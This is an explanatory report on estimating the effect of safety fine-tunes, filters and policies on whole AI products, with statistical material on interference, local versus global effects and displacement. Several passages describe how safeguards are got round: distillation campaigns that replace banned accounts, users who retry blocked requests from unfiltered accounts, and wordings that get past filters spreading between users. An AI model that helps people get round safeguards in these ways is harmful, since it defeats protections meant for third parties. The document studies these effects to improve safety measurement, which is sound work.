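# Measuring the Effect of a Safety Change Made to a Whole AI Product

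## What is being tested, and why one product is a hard case

An AI chat product consists of a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) and the software and rules that a company puts around it. Companies often change these products, sometimes to reduce harm. The effect of such a safety change is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, over the same period and with the same people. Once the change is in place, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so that has to be estimated.

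The standard tool is the randomised experiment. According to *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023), psychologists introduced it nearly 140 years ago, and web companies now run it continuously as A/B testing. It works well for a new button, but much less well for a safety change that reaches every user of a product at once.

### Fine-tunes, filters and policies

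A safety fine-tune changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine which text the model produces. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that on 3 October 2025 the company updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress more reliably and guide people towards help. Because the same weights produce every reply, a fine-tune meant to improve replies to people in crisis can also alter replies about tax returns.

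A filter blocks or reroutes some of a model's inputs or outputs without changing its weights. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average. The rerouting depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect forbidden tasks but sometimes flag harmless requests (false positives) or miss dangerous ones (false negatives). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to block almost all biology queries at launch and accept the false positives. In August, Anthropic released a retrained classifier that cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's own testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per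 session.

A policy changes who may do what. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a policy under which Anthropic lifted some safeguards on a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, and offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The effect of such a policy depends on who applies and whether the company can tell a security engineer from someone posing as one.

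Companies often ship several safety changes together. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in the autumn of 2025 the company retrained the default model, expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. If users fared better afterwards, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the retraining.

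### How an ordinary user-level test works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a shorter welcome message makes people more likely to return the next day. It runs a user-level test, an experiment that randomly gives each user the old or the new version.

The usual notation, which Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, traces to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923, gives each user *i* two potential outcomes. *Y*ᵢ(1) is what would happen if user *i* got the new message, and *Y*ᵢ(0) is what would happen if the same user got the old one. Here each is 1 if the user returns and 0 if not. The effect on that user is *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0), and nobody will ever see it, because the user gets one message and the other outcome stays hypothetical. So the developer aims at an average over all *n* users:

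τ = (1/*n*) Σ [*Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)]

This τ is the estimand, the exact quantity that the study sets out to estimate. The developer should settle it before choosing any method.

How users come to have one version or the other can greatly change the result of comparing them. Ding simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment lowers the outcome by about 0.5 on average. One doctor knows every patient's individual effect and treats only those whose outcome it will not lower, and the treated patients then score 2.17 higher than the untreated ones. A second doctor knows none of the effects and flips a coin for each patient, which gives a difference of −0.55, close to the truth. A company that let people opt in to a safety mode and compared them with everyone else would be somewhere between the two doctors, without knowing which one it was closer to.

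With random assignment, the estimate is simply the difference in means: the average outcome among users with the new version minus the average among users with the old one. Neyman proved that this difference equals τ on average over all the ways the random draw could have gone. Any single draw will miss by some amount, and the standard error measures the typical size of the miss:

SE = √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₀²/*n*₀)

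Here *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of users in the two groups, and *s*₁² and *s*₀² are the variances of the outcome within them. The exact formula also subtracts a term for how much the effect varies between users. Nobody can calculate that term, because it requires both potential outcomes for the same person. Leaving it out makes the standard error too large, if anything, which is safer than making it too small.

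Suppose 100,000 users get each message, and 40.5% of those with the new one return, compared with 40.0% of those with the old. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with frequency *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), about 0.24 in both groups, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from roughly 0.07 to 0.93 points. The new message probably helps, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. Halving the standard error would take four times as many users.

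Large companies have automated all of this. *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022) describes firms that run hundreds or thousands of such tests at once, each on millions of users. Their assignment software has to answer hundreds of thousands of queries per second, keep assignments independent across tests, and give a returning user the same version as before.

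Chatbot developers use the method too. *SAGE*, a system for improving the instructions given to a model, went through eight rounds of testing on a mental-health chatbot. In each round, the team compared versions by the share of users who came back the next day. *SAGE* (2026) reports that a separate automated check scored the chatbot's messages for safety violations and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Among the versions the team adopted, violations never exceeded 0.04% of the messages checked, and sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%.

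### The assumption behind the arithmetic

Writing *Y*ᵢ(1) with a single number in the brackets already assumes something. It assumes that user *i*'s outcome depends only on user *i*'s own version, and that "version 1" means one definite thing. The statistician Donald Rubin named the combination the stable unit treatment value assumption, usually shortened to SUTVA. Its two parts are:

- **No interference.** A unit's outcome does not depend on which version other units received. In Rubin's 1986 wording, which *Regression and Causality* (2020) reproduces, it stays the same "no matter what treatments the other units receive". Flu vaccination breaks this condition, since a person's risk falls when their friends get the shot.
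- **No hidden versions of the treatment.** Everyone whom the study records as treated received the same thing, at least as far as the outcome is concerned. A study of "smoking" breaks this condition if some kinds of cigarette do more damage than others.

A product-wide safety change makes the first condition hard to meet because one person's version can affect another person's outcome. Users can share the model's answers or borrow an account that the change has not reached. The second condition is hard to meet because the "new version" of a large product is a changing mix of models, instructions, classifiers and servers, so two people in the same arm of a test may have used different combinations.

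Under interference, one user's outcome can depend on other users' assignments. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems*, therefore replace *Y*ᵢ(*Z*ᵢ), where *Z*ᵢ is user *i*'s own assignment, with *Y*ᵢ(*Z*), where *Z* lists everyone's assignments. With two users, each has four potential outcomes instead of two, and with ten users, each has 1,024. "The effect on user *i*" has no single meaning until the other users' assignments are specified. For a launch, the comparison that matters is usually the global effect, which is the difference between giving everyone the new version and giving everyone the old one.

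Researchers who work on these experiments regard interference as an ordinary problem. Ugander and colleagues (2013), in *Graph cluster randomization*, wrote that A/B tests "critically assume" its absence even though social products are built around users affecting one another. Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms*, called the assumption "rarely tenable" on large technology platforms and devised a test for violations, which they tried at LinkedIn. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* argues that SUTVA fails in most experiments that compare machine-learning models, even without a social network. But even when the assumption is false, the ordinary estimate will be nearly right if users barely affect one another.

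Hidden versions get less attention, and AI products offer unusually clear examples. In August 2025 a routing error began sending some requests for one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers configured for a different purpose, so people nominally using the same model were served differently. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong kind of server tended to stay there.

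Claude Code had a similar episode in the spring of 2026. Over six weeks, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to be brief that made the model's code worse. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* acknowledges that the combined effect looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce.

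Sometimes the company deliberately hides which version of the product a user received. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of launch safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop competing models. These safeguards made answers less effective without notifying the user, whereas the biology filter visibly switches the user to another model. An outside researcher comparing users would therefore not know whose answers had been weakened. The biology filter was not a stable treatment either, because it sent blocked queries to Claude Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 by August.

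A developer can partly repair the definition by defining "the new version" as the mixture the product served in a stated period, and by logging what each user got. The estimate then holds for that mixture, but it may not hold after the next retuning.

A more basic difficulty arises when the whole product changes on one day. Nobody is left on the old version, so *n*₀ is zero and the difference in means can't be calculated. Last month's product can't simply stand in for the missing group, as an example from Ding shows. Someone with a headache takes an aspirin, and the headache goes. The person before the pill and the person after it are two different experimental units, with four potential outcomes between them. We observe only one outcome for each unit, so we don't know whether the headache would have gone without the aspirin. Similarly, a chat product's users, the news and the product's other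 updates all differ between September and October, and there is only one product to observe.

### A running example

In this invented example, a chat product has 10 million weekly users in 40 regions of 250,000 users each. Its makers are adding a filter against one category of harmful request. A classifier checks each request, and if it places the request in that category, the user gets a refusal instead of an answer.

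The makers might ask whether the replies people receive from the product changed. They would want to know how often a request in the category still gets a useful answer, and how often the filter refuses something harmless. Companies publish a good deal of this evidence. After its 2025 update, OpenAI estimated that undesired replies in difficult mental-health conversations had fallen by 65% in real traffic, compared with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies. The two figures have different baselines, so they don't conflict. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses for long conversations about suicide and self-harm, measured on test conversations that the company designed to resemble high-risk ones.

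They might also ask whether users fared better. Those percentages can't show whether they did, because they come from grading replies, not from following the people who read them. Next-day return, the measure in the *SAGE* tests, does concern users, but a person may come back to a chatbot because it helped or because they have come to depend on it. In the invented product, the users to consider include those the filter refuses by mistake.

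The makers might also ask whether the filter reduced harm in the world, which was presumably its purpose. The victims of a harmful request may never have used the product. A user who is refused may get the same help elsewhere, so a filter could stop nearly every request in its category without reducing harm. Measuring the filter's effects on replies, on users' lives and on harm to outsiders requires a different design for each.

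## The effect on one user and the effect of changing the product for everyone

Suppose the makers of the invented chat product switch on their filter for one user out of 10 million. When the filter refuses that user's request, a friend who still has the old version can make the request instead. If the makers switch the filter on for everyone, it refuses the friend's request too.

To put the two situations in symbols, split the list of assignments in *Y*ᵢ(*Z*) into user *i*'s own version and the version that everyone else has. *Y*ᵢ(1, 0) is the outcome for user *i* when only that user has the new version, *Y*ᵢ(1, 1) is the outcome when everyone has it, and *Y*ᵢ(0, 0) is the outcome when nobody does. Then:

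local effect on user *i* = *Y*ᵢ(1, 0) − *Y*ᵢ(0, 0)

global effect on user *i* = *Y*ᵢ(1, 1) − *Y*ᵢ(0, 0)

Averaging each over all users gives the local and global effects of the change. Both start from a world where everyone has the old version, so subtracting one from the other leaves:

global − local = *Y*ᵢ(1, 1) − *Y*ᵢ(1, 0)

The effect on one user and the effect of changing the product for everyone differ by what happens to a user who already has the new version when everyone else gets it too. Without interference, this difference is zero, so an ordinary user-level test estimates both effects. With interference, the difference can be large, and it can be positive or negative.

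### Small trials and mass adoption

Much of the argument over social media and teenagers' mental health depends on this difference. In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) examines the claim that social media is a major cause of the decline in US teenagers' mental health since 2012. Critics point to randomised trials in which people who quit social media feel only slightly better. They argue that quitting should help much more if social media were the main cause.

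*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election and paid more than a quarter of them to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. According to Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*, deactivating Facebook was about 15% as effective as the average psychological intervention, and deactivating Instagram about 22%. The university called this a meaningful improvement, while the magazine Reason (2025) saw little evidence that social media hurts its users. But both were discussing the effect on people who left while nearly everyone they knew stayed.

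Felton argues that such trials estimate a different quantity from the one in dispute. One reason is that the trials study people who quit, usually after years of use, whereas the claim is about teenagers who join. Felton imagines Alice, who has used social media heavily for two years and constantly compares herself with other people. Three weeks away may do little to break the habit. Bill, who has never used social media, might pick up the same habit within three weeks of joining. The effect of joining could therefore be larger than the effect of quitting, and a trial of quitting can't include people like Bill.

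Many trials also last one to three weeks, but teenagers use social media for years. A three-year break might help Alice far more than a three-week one, or it might help her less if the improvement fades with the novelty. Nobody can know in advance whether a short trial will overestimate or underestimate the long-term effect.

Felton focuses mostly on scale, comparing two hypothetical trials in which high school students quit social media. In the smaller trial, researchers pick one user in each of many schools and randomly choose which of these students should quit. In the larger trial, they randomly choose whole schools, and everyone in the chosen schools quits. If a student called Alice quits in the smaller trial, her friends still show her posts, and their anxiety may still affect her. They may also socialise mostly online, so that quitting leaves her isolated. In the larger trial, these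 influences mostly disappear. Felton compares Alice to the only person who quits smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated building full of heavy smokers. That person's lungs would benefit much more if everyone in the building quit.

Some influences would remain even in the larger trial. If news outlets publish gloomier stories because those spread better online, Alice will keep reading them until a large part of the country leaves social media. Institutions can also adapt in helpful ways, for example when widespread use pushes companies to remove harmful content, so the global effect could be smaller than the local one.

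The makers of the filter would have the same difficulties. A two-week test on people who are used to an unfiltered product doesn't show how newcomers would behave if they had only known the filtered one, or what users will do after a year of learning to rephrase their requests.

The critics can still fairly reply that a claim about a global effect needs its own evidence. On Felton's argument, small trial results are compatible with large harm from mass adoption, but they are equally compatible with no such harm. Felton accepts this, does not endorse the claim of large harm outright, and notes that economic conditions have plausibly hurt teenagers too. Anyone who can attribute every disappointing trial to spillovers should also make a prediction that could fail. Felton predicts that, if scale matters, studies of whole schools or countries should find larger effects than comparable studies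 of individuals.

So far there is little evidence either way. Felton cites one trial, by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani (2026), that assigned groups of people together and gives suggestive evidence of larger effects per person. But only about 33% of the other people in each participant's group complied with the request to deactivate. School phone bans are another test, but a weak one, because pupils can still use social media at home. A company whose user-level test shows a disappointing result likewise needs evidence before claiming that its filter will work better once everyone has it.

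### Four effects of one vaccine

Vaccine researchers have more terms for this problem. In 2008 the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects for a population divided into groups, such as towns. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains their main assumption, partial interference, which means that people can affect others in their own group but not people in other groups. In the corresponding two-stage experiment, researchers first randomly decide what share of each town to vaccinate, then randomly choose who in the town gets the vaccine.

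The following invented figures show infections per 1,000 people over one winter. The vaccine cuts each person's risk by 60%, and everyone's risk also falls as more of the town gets vaccinated.

| Share of town vaccinated | Unvaccinated people | Vaccinated people | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 (one person alone) | 100 |
| Half | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| All | 10 (one person alone) | 4 | 4 |

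Comparing a half-vaccinated town with an unvaccinated one gives the four effects:

- The direct effect compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same half-vaccinated town: 50 − 20 = 30 fewer infections per 1,000.
- The indirect effect compares unvaccinated people in the two towns: 100 − 50 = 50 fewer.
- The total effect compares vaccinated people in the half-vaccinated town with unvaccinated people in the other: 100 − 20 = 80 fewer. It is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.
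- The overall effect compares everyone in one town with everyone in the other: 100 − 35 = 65 fewer.

The local effect is the direct effect when nobody else has the vaccine, which is 100 − 40 = 60. The global effect is the overall effect of vaccinating everyone instead of nobody, which is 100 − 4 = 96.

A user-level test that vaccinated half the town would estimate neither of these. It would show a difference of 30, less than a third of the global effect. Near full coverage, the difference would be only 6, because little disease would be left for the vaccine to prevent. A company could underestimate a safety change in the same way if it kept a few users on the old version and compared them with everyone else. Felton makes a related point about trials that recruit many students from one university. When participants know one another, the trial estimates an average of direct effects under whatever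 mix of assignments it happened to create, rather than a purely local effect.

### Job counselling in France

The user-level test understates the benefit in the vaccine example, where everyone gains, but it can overstate the benefit when people compete for something scarce. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, using a French programme that paid private agencies to help unemployed graduates find work. Each participant was supposed to meet a dedicated caseworker at least once a week.

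The researchers randomised offers of counselling in two stages. They sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered counselling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which eligible job seekers in each area got the offer. Eligible people were under 30, had at least a two-year degree, and had been out of work or underemployed for six months, or for 12 of the previous 18 months. The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start and who answered a survey eight months later.

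The table gives the effects of an offer in percentage points. The direct effect is the difference in outcomes between people with and without an offer in areas that had the programme. The indirect effect is the difference in outcomes between people without an offer in those areas and people in areas that had no programme.

| People and outcome | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, fixed-term contract of six months or more | +2.3 | −1.3 | +1.0 |
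| All, any long-term job | +2.5 | −2.1 | +0.3 |
| Men, any long-term job | +3.7 | −4.3 | −0.6 |
| Women, any long-term job | +1.9 | −1.0 | +0.9 |

Most of the 2.5-point advantage came from the other job seekers doing worse. In a conventional trial run inside each town, researchers would have found that advantage and judged the programme a success. None of the totals is statistically distinguishable from zero.

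Only 43% of the people offered the programme in this sample took it up, so the researchers also estimated the effect of taking part. For every 1,000 participants, 57 more had long-term jobs than would be expected from comparing them with non-participants nearby, but the gain was only 36 when the comparison was with areas that had no programme. There were also about 2,300 eligible non-participants in the same areas for every 1,000 participants, and an indirect effect of −2.1 points means that about 48 of them missed out on a job. On these figures, more people missed out on jobs because of the programme than gained them. Crépon and colleagues caution against taking the negative total seriously, since the uncertainty easily includes zero, but they could not rule out that the programme had no net benefit.

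Counselling cost 585 euros more per person than the regular service. Spending 100,000 euros on it would have got 9.7 extra people into long-term work within eight months if we ignore the people who lost out, but no extra people if we count them. The participants' advantage had also disappeared by the twelfth month.

The evidence for crowding out is mixed. As the theory predicts, losses were largest where jobs were scarce, at 7.7 points in areas of high unemployment once the 2008 recession had begun, compared with a negligible 0.9 points elsewhere. Losses should also grow with the share of people who get counselling, but the researchers could not detect this. That may be because eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so raising the share of them offered counselling from 25% to 75% added offers for fewer than 10% of young job seekers. The researchers had no data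 on how less educated job seekers fared, so the true losses could be larger than 48.

These effects were visible only because some areas had no programme. Crépon and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, a policy could look successful when its only effect was to harm the control group.

### Five people and a misleading comparison

Delarue and Lobel (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Static Estimators under Interference*, give a small example of that extreme. Five people all affect one another, and each person's outcome lies between −1 (worst) and 1 (best). A person's outcome is 1 minus half the number of other people who have the treatment:

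*Y*ᵢ = 1 − ½ × (number of other people treated)

A person's own treatment does not appear in the formula, so it has no effect on that person's score. It lowers the score of each of the other four people by half a point.

| People treated | Outcome of each treated person | Outcome of each control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1 | ½ | +½ |
| 2 | ½ | 0 | +½ |
| 3 | 0 | −½ | +½ |
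| 4 | −½ | −1 | +½ |
| 5 | −1 | – | – |

Whenever some people have the treatment and others don't, the treated do better by ½, but only because their own machine doesn't bother them. If three people are treated, each of them suffers from two other people's machines and ends up at 0, while each control suffers from all three and ends up at −½.

But treating everyone lowers each person's outcome from 1 to −1, so the global effect is −2 per person, the worst the scale allows. The local effect is zero, because a lone treated person stays at 1. A developer who ran this experiment would see a gain of ½ in every mixed assignment and launch the product, which would lower everyone's outcome to −1. Repeating the experiment wouldn't help, because it would show the same gain each time.

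### When the best estimate is zero

Delarue and Lobel use the same construction to prove a general result. They imagine an adversary who chooses the outcomes that will most mislead the experimenter, within some limits:

- Every outcome lies between −1 and 1. Without such a limit the adversary could make the error as large as it liked.
- Each unit has *d* neighbours, and changing one neighbour's version moves the unit's outcome by at most δ. Units that are not neighbours have no effect on each other.
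- The network is symmetric, in the sense that it looks the same from every unit's position.

The experimenter gives each unit the new version independently with probability *p*, and must then use a static estimator. This estimator weights each outcome only by whether that unit had the new or the old version, regardless of which version its neighbours had.

The theorem covers an even split, *p* = 1/2. Once δ reaches 2/*d*, no static estimator has a smaller worst-case mean squared error than always estimating zero. The threshold is 2/*d* because a unit's own version can change its outcome by at most 2, the full width of the scale. If each of *d* neighbours can change it by 2/*d*, together they can also change it by 2, and the data no longer show which of the two influences was at work.

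The five-person example is exactly at this threshold because each person has four neighbours and 2/4 = ½. When each person has an even chance of being treated, the standard static estimator, Horvitz–Thompson, is twice the sum of the treated outcomes minus twice the sum of the control outcomes. The true global effect, summed over the five people, is −10. Across the 32 equally likely treatment assignments, the estimator averages zero and has a mean squared error of 110. Always answering zero is also a bad estimate, but its mean squared error is lower, at 10² = 100.

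A result of zero here means the experiment can't settle the question, so it should not reassure anyone that the treatment is harmless.

The more closely a company's product resembles the adversary's, the more this should worry the company. With 100 neighbours, each needs to move a user's outcome by only 0.02, or 1% of the full range, to reach the threshold. But the worst case also requires all these influences to push in the same direction, and in a real product many would probably cancel out. Real networks of users are also not symmetric. The theorem does not rule out methods that use information about who is connected to whom, or experiments that randomise whole groups. It is best read as a warning about the ordinary user-level test when interference is strong.

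Delarue and Lobel also studied uneven splits. They found that if one version goes to more units than the other, and there are enough units, it is best to ignore the smaller group when interference is strong. Once δ passes 1/*d*, the worst-case error keeps falling as the split becomes more uneven, and the limit is to give everyone the new version. The outcomes under universal treatment can then be measured directly, with no interference to correct for, but the outcomes if nobody had the new version remain unknown. Delarue and Lobel advise using prior knowledge to put bounds on those unknown outcomes.

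Suppose the makers launch the filter for everyone and then count 20 useful answers to harmful requests per 100,000 users each week. If they have good reason to think the number would have been between 30 and 60 without the filter, the filter prevented between 10 and 40. If they can only narrow the range to between 15 and 60, they can't rule out that the filter made things slightly worse. All of the uncertainty in this calculation comes from estimating the number without the filter, so the result depends on how well they can justify that range.

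The advice is based only on estimation error and leaves out the harm that could result from giving everyone a version that turns out to be harmful. That omission may be acceptable for a filter whose worst likely fault is refusing too much. But a company about to loosen a safeguard would have good reason to start with a small test, even if its estimate is biased.

### Which decisions need which effect

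The global effect matters as much when withdrawing a change from everyone as when launching it. In *Global Average Treatment Effects for Individualized Randomization Experiments with Aggregate Data*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) work out when a user-level test can measure this effect on a ride-hailing platform. The platform subsidizes some passengers, who share drivers with everyone else. Under their model, the difference between subsidized and unsubsidized passengers equals the global effect only if expected supply and demand would be the same whether everyone or no one received the subsidy. They consider this unlikely in practice. The equivalent condition is more plausible for a chatbot's welcome message, since one user's greeting hardly affects other users.

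The local effect is useful for decisions about one person. Felton notes that trials of individuals can help someone decide whether to quit social media, or help a parent decide whether a child should join. Similarly, a user deciding whether to turn on an optional safety mode should care about its effect on one person while everyone else carries on as before. That estimate no longer holds once millions of users make the same choice.

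Many safety rules cover only some of a product's users, such as new accounts or people under 18. For these rules, the relevant quantity is the overall effect, which compares covering that group with covering nobody and averages over all users, including those outside the rule. The indirect effect is worth estimating separately because it shows whether helping the covered group harms the people left out, as happened to some of the French job seekers.

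Investigating why harm fell last year requires a different approach. Felton calls this a question about the causes of an effect, whereas a trial estimates the effects of a cause. Felton knows of no formal method for answering it for a population-wide trend, so investigators have to rule out rival explanations one by one.

A company might also exempt a few trusted users from a filter that everyone else keeps. The starting point is now full coverage, and the effect of the exemption on an exempt user is *Y*ᵢ(0, 1) − *Y*ᵢ(1, 1). In the vaccine example, skipping the vaccine adds only 6 infections per 1,000 in a fully vaccinated town, compared with 60 in an unvaccinated one. The smaller figure holds only while exemptions remain rare. Ending vaccination for the whole town adds 96 infections per 1,000, which is 16 times as many. A company would make the same kind of error if it used the effect of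 a few exemptions to justify exempting everyone.

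## How users of one AI product affect one another

Most chatbot conversations are private, which is the best reason to think an ordinary user-level test will be accurate enough. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, treat a conversation as the joint product of a person and an AI. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll both get a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist soon steers it towards civility, while the troll insults it and the exchange escalates. The conversations differ because the people do, and neither would have gone differently if the other person had received another version of the chatbot.

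For some outcomes, treating users as separate in this way is a reasonable approximation. For example, the version a user's neighbour has hardly affects whether the invented filter wrongly refuses the user's question about cleaning products.

Treating users as independent is a worse approximation when the outcome is harm. Someone who wants a harmful answer can look for it elsewhere, pass it on, or use it against a person who has never opened the product. Users who have never met can also affect one another through the company's training data and the staff who review its reports.

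### Blocked attempts that move to another account

Displacement means that blocked behaviour moves to another account, product or place instead of stopping. During a user-level test, the nearest alternative may be an account that still has the old version, because companies usually randomise accounts and one person may have access to several.

Suppose users of the invented product make 10,000 harmful attempts a week, split evenly between the two arms of a test. Without the filter, every attempt succeeds. The filter blocks 80%, so 4,000 of the 5,000 attempts in the filtered arm fail and 1,000 succeed. Users then retry half of the blocked attempts from control accounts, where they succeed. The control arm then has 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 successes, and the filter appears to cut harm by 1 − 1,000/7,000, or 86%.

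When the makers switch the filter on for everyone, no unfiltered accounts remain. The filter blocks 8,000 of the 10,000 attempts, so successes inside the product fall by 80%. The error in the number of successes is much larger than the error of six percentage points. The two arms differ by 6,000 successes, and doubling that to cover the whole product suggests that the filter would prevent 12,000 successes a week, when there were only 10,000 attempts to begin with.

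There is good evidence that determined misusers replace banned accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three AI companies to copy the capabilities of its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one took its place, and a single reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. One of the companies redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. But these were well-funded organisations, so their persistence is a poor guide to how a lone user reacts to a refusal. Anthropic does not report the share of blocked activity that came back, and the example depends on that number.

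### Blocked attempts that move to another product

Once everyone has the filter, a blocked user can still try a competitor. If half of the 8,000 blocked attempts succeed on other products, total harm falls from 10,000 successes to 2,000 + 4,000 = 6,000. The cut in total harm is then 40%, half of what the company would see in its own logs. In general:

cut in total harm = *b*(1 − *s*)

Here *b* is the share of attempts that the filter blocks and *s* is the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere. If *b* is 80%, the cut is 60% when a quarter of blocked attempts succeed elsewhere, and zero when all of them do. A user-level test can't estimate *s*, because attempts on other products appear in neither arm.

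Some evidence on displacement comes from restrictions on sexual deepfakes, which are synthetic explicit images of real people made without their consent. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for them, shut down after losing a critical service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025.

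They estimated how many posts each deepfake section would have had without the two events, using a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections. They then repeated the analysis, treating each of those other sections in turn as the affected one. A rank of 1 means the deepfake section differed more from its estimate than any other section did from its own, relative to how well each estimate had fitted before the vote.

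| Site and section | Average weekly posts compared with forecast | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8 of 48 |

Three sections grew, and two showed no clear change. In those two, displacement was small or absent, although people on Website B choose their own labels and may have stopped using "fakes" and "celebrities". Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity between sites.

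The evidence that nothing suppressed activity on these sites is stronger than the evidence that the activity moved there from MrDeepfakes. Posts on Website A began to climb in mid-March, before the vote and around a British regulatory deadline, and 4chan was offline for 11 days shortly before the vote. MrDeepfakes also had only 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and the increase on Website A was more than five times that. Unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier towards the end, most of the growth probably had another source, such as better image tools.

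Earlier cases also point to displacement. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that after Reddit banned its deepfake community in February 2018, many members moved to MrDeepfakes. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) concludes that action by one platform is necessary but not enough unless other providers coordinate with it.

The wider research on bans is mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite some studies in which bans reduced activity and toxicity on the platform that imposed them, and others in which users carried on elsewhere. These findings are compatible, because a fall on the original platform doesn't measure what users do elsewhere. That fall corresponds to the 80% in the example, and the cut in total harm could still be 80%, 40% or nothing.

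### Prompts and answers passed between users

Users in different arms of a test can affect one another by sharing answers from their private chats. A user in the control arm can get an answer that the filter would have blocked and forward it to a friend in the filtered arm. If the company measures harm by who ends up with the answer, the two arms will look too similar, and the test will understate the filter's effect. Sharing helpful answers can bias the test in the same direction, for example when someone passes on better crisis advice from the new version to a friend who has the old one.

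Shared prompts can make a test overstate how well a safety filter will work. While only a small group has the filter, few people have any reason to look for wordings that get past it. Once everyone has it, a wording that one person finds can spread to thousands of others.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects*, model how sharing multiplies an effect on content platforms. In a simple version, each view of an item leads to *d* more views through sharing, and each of those leads to another *d*. If *d* is below 1, the extra views add up to:

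*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*)

Suppose a product change raises *d* from 0.2 to 0.3. The first round of sharing then produces 0.1 more views, and the total across all rounds rises by 0.18, from 0.25 to 0.43. An experiment that counted only the first round would miss 44% of the effect. Comparing how much shared content people in the two arms receive would miss nearly all of it, because the effect depends on the sender's version and senders reach people in both arms.

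Cheng and colleagues correct for this with logs that connect each view to the person who shared the item, and a large social network now uses their method. A chatbot company could do the same for its own share links, but it has no such record when someone pastes an answer into a messaging app.

Users of private chatbots talk to one another. Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, collected 1.38 million posts by 391,191 Reddit users from 60 communities, which they found by searching for AI romance and companionship. They then analysed 3,383 posts in which people described their own romantic relationships with chatbots. Over time, these posts became less about intimacy and more about platform rules and technical problems. A user who still has the old version can therefore easily hear about the new one. Chang and colleagues did not study how often such talk changes what people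 do in their own chats.

### Grok's public images on X

Grok, xAI's chatbot, is part of the social network X, where much of its output is public. A user can ask it in a thread to alter someone's photograph, and the result appears in the same thread. Grok therefore combines requesting, making and publishing an abusive image, which used to be separate steps.

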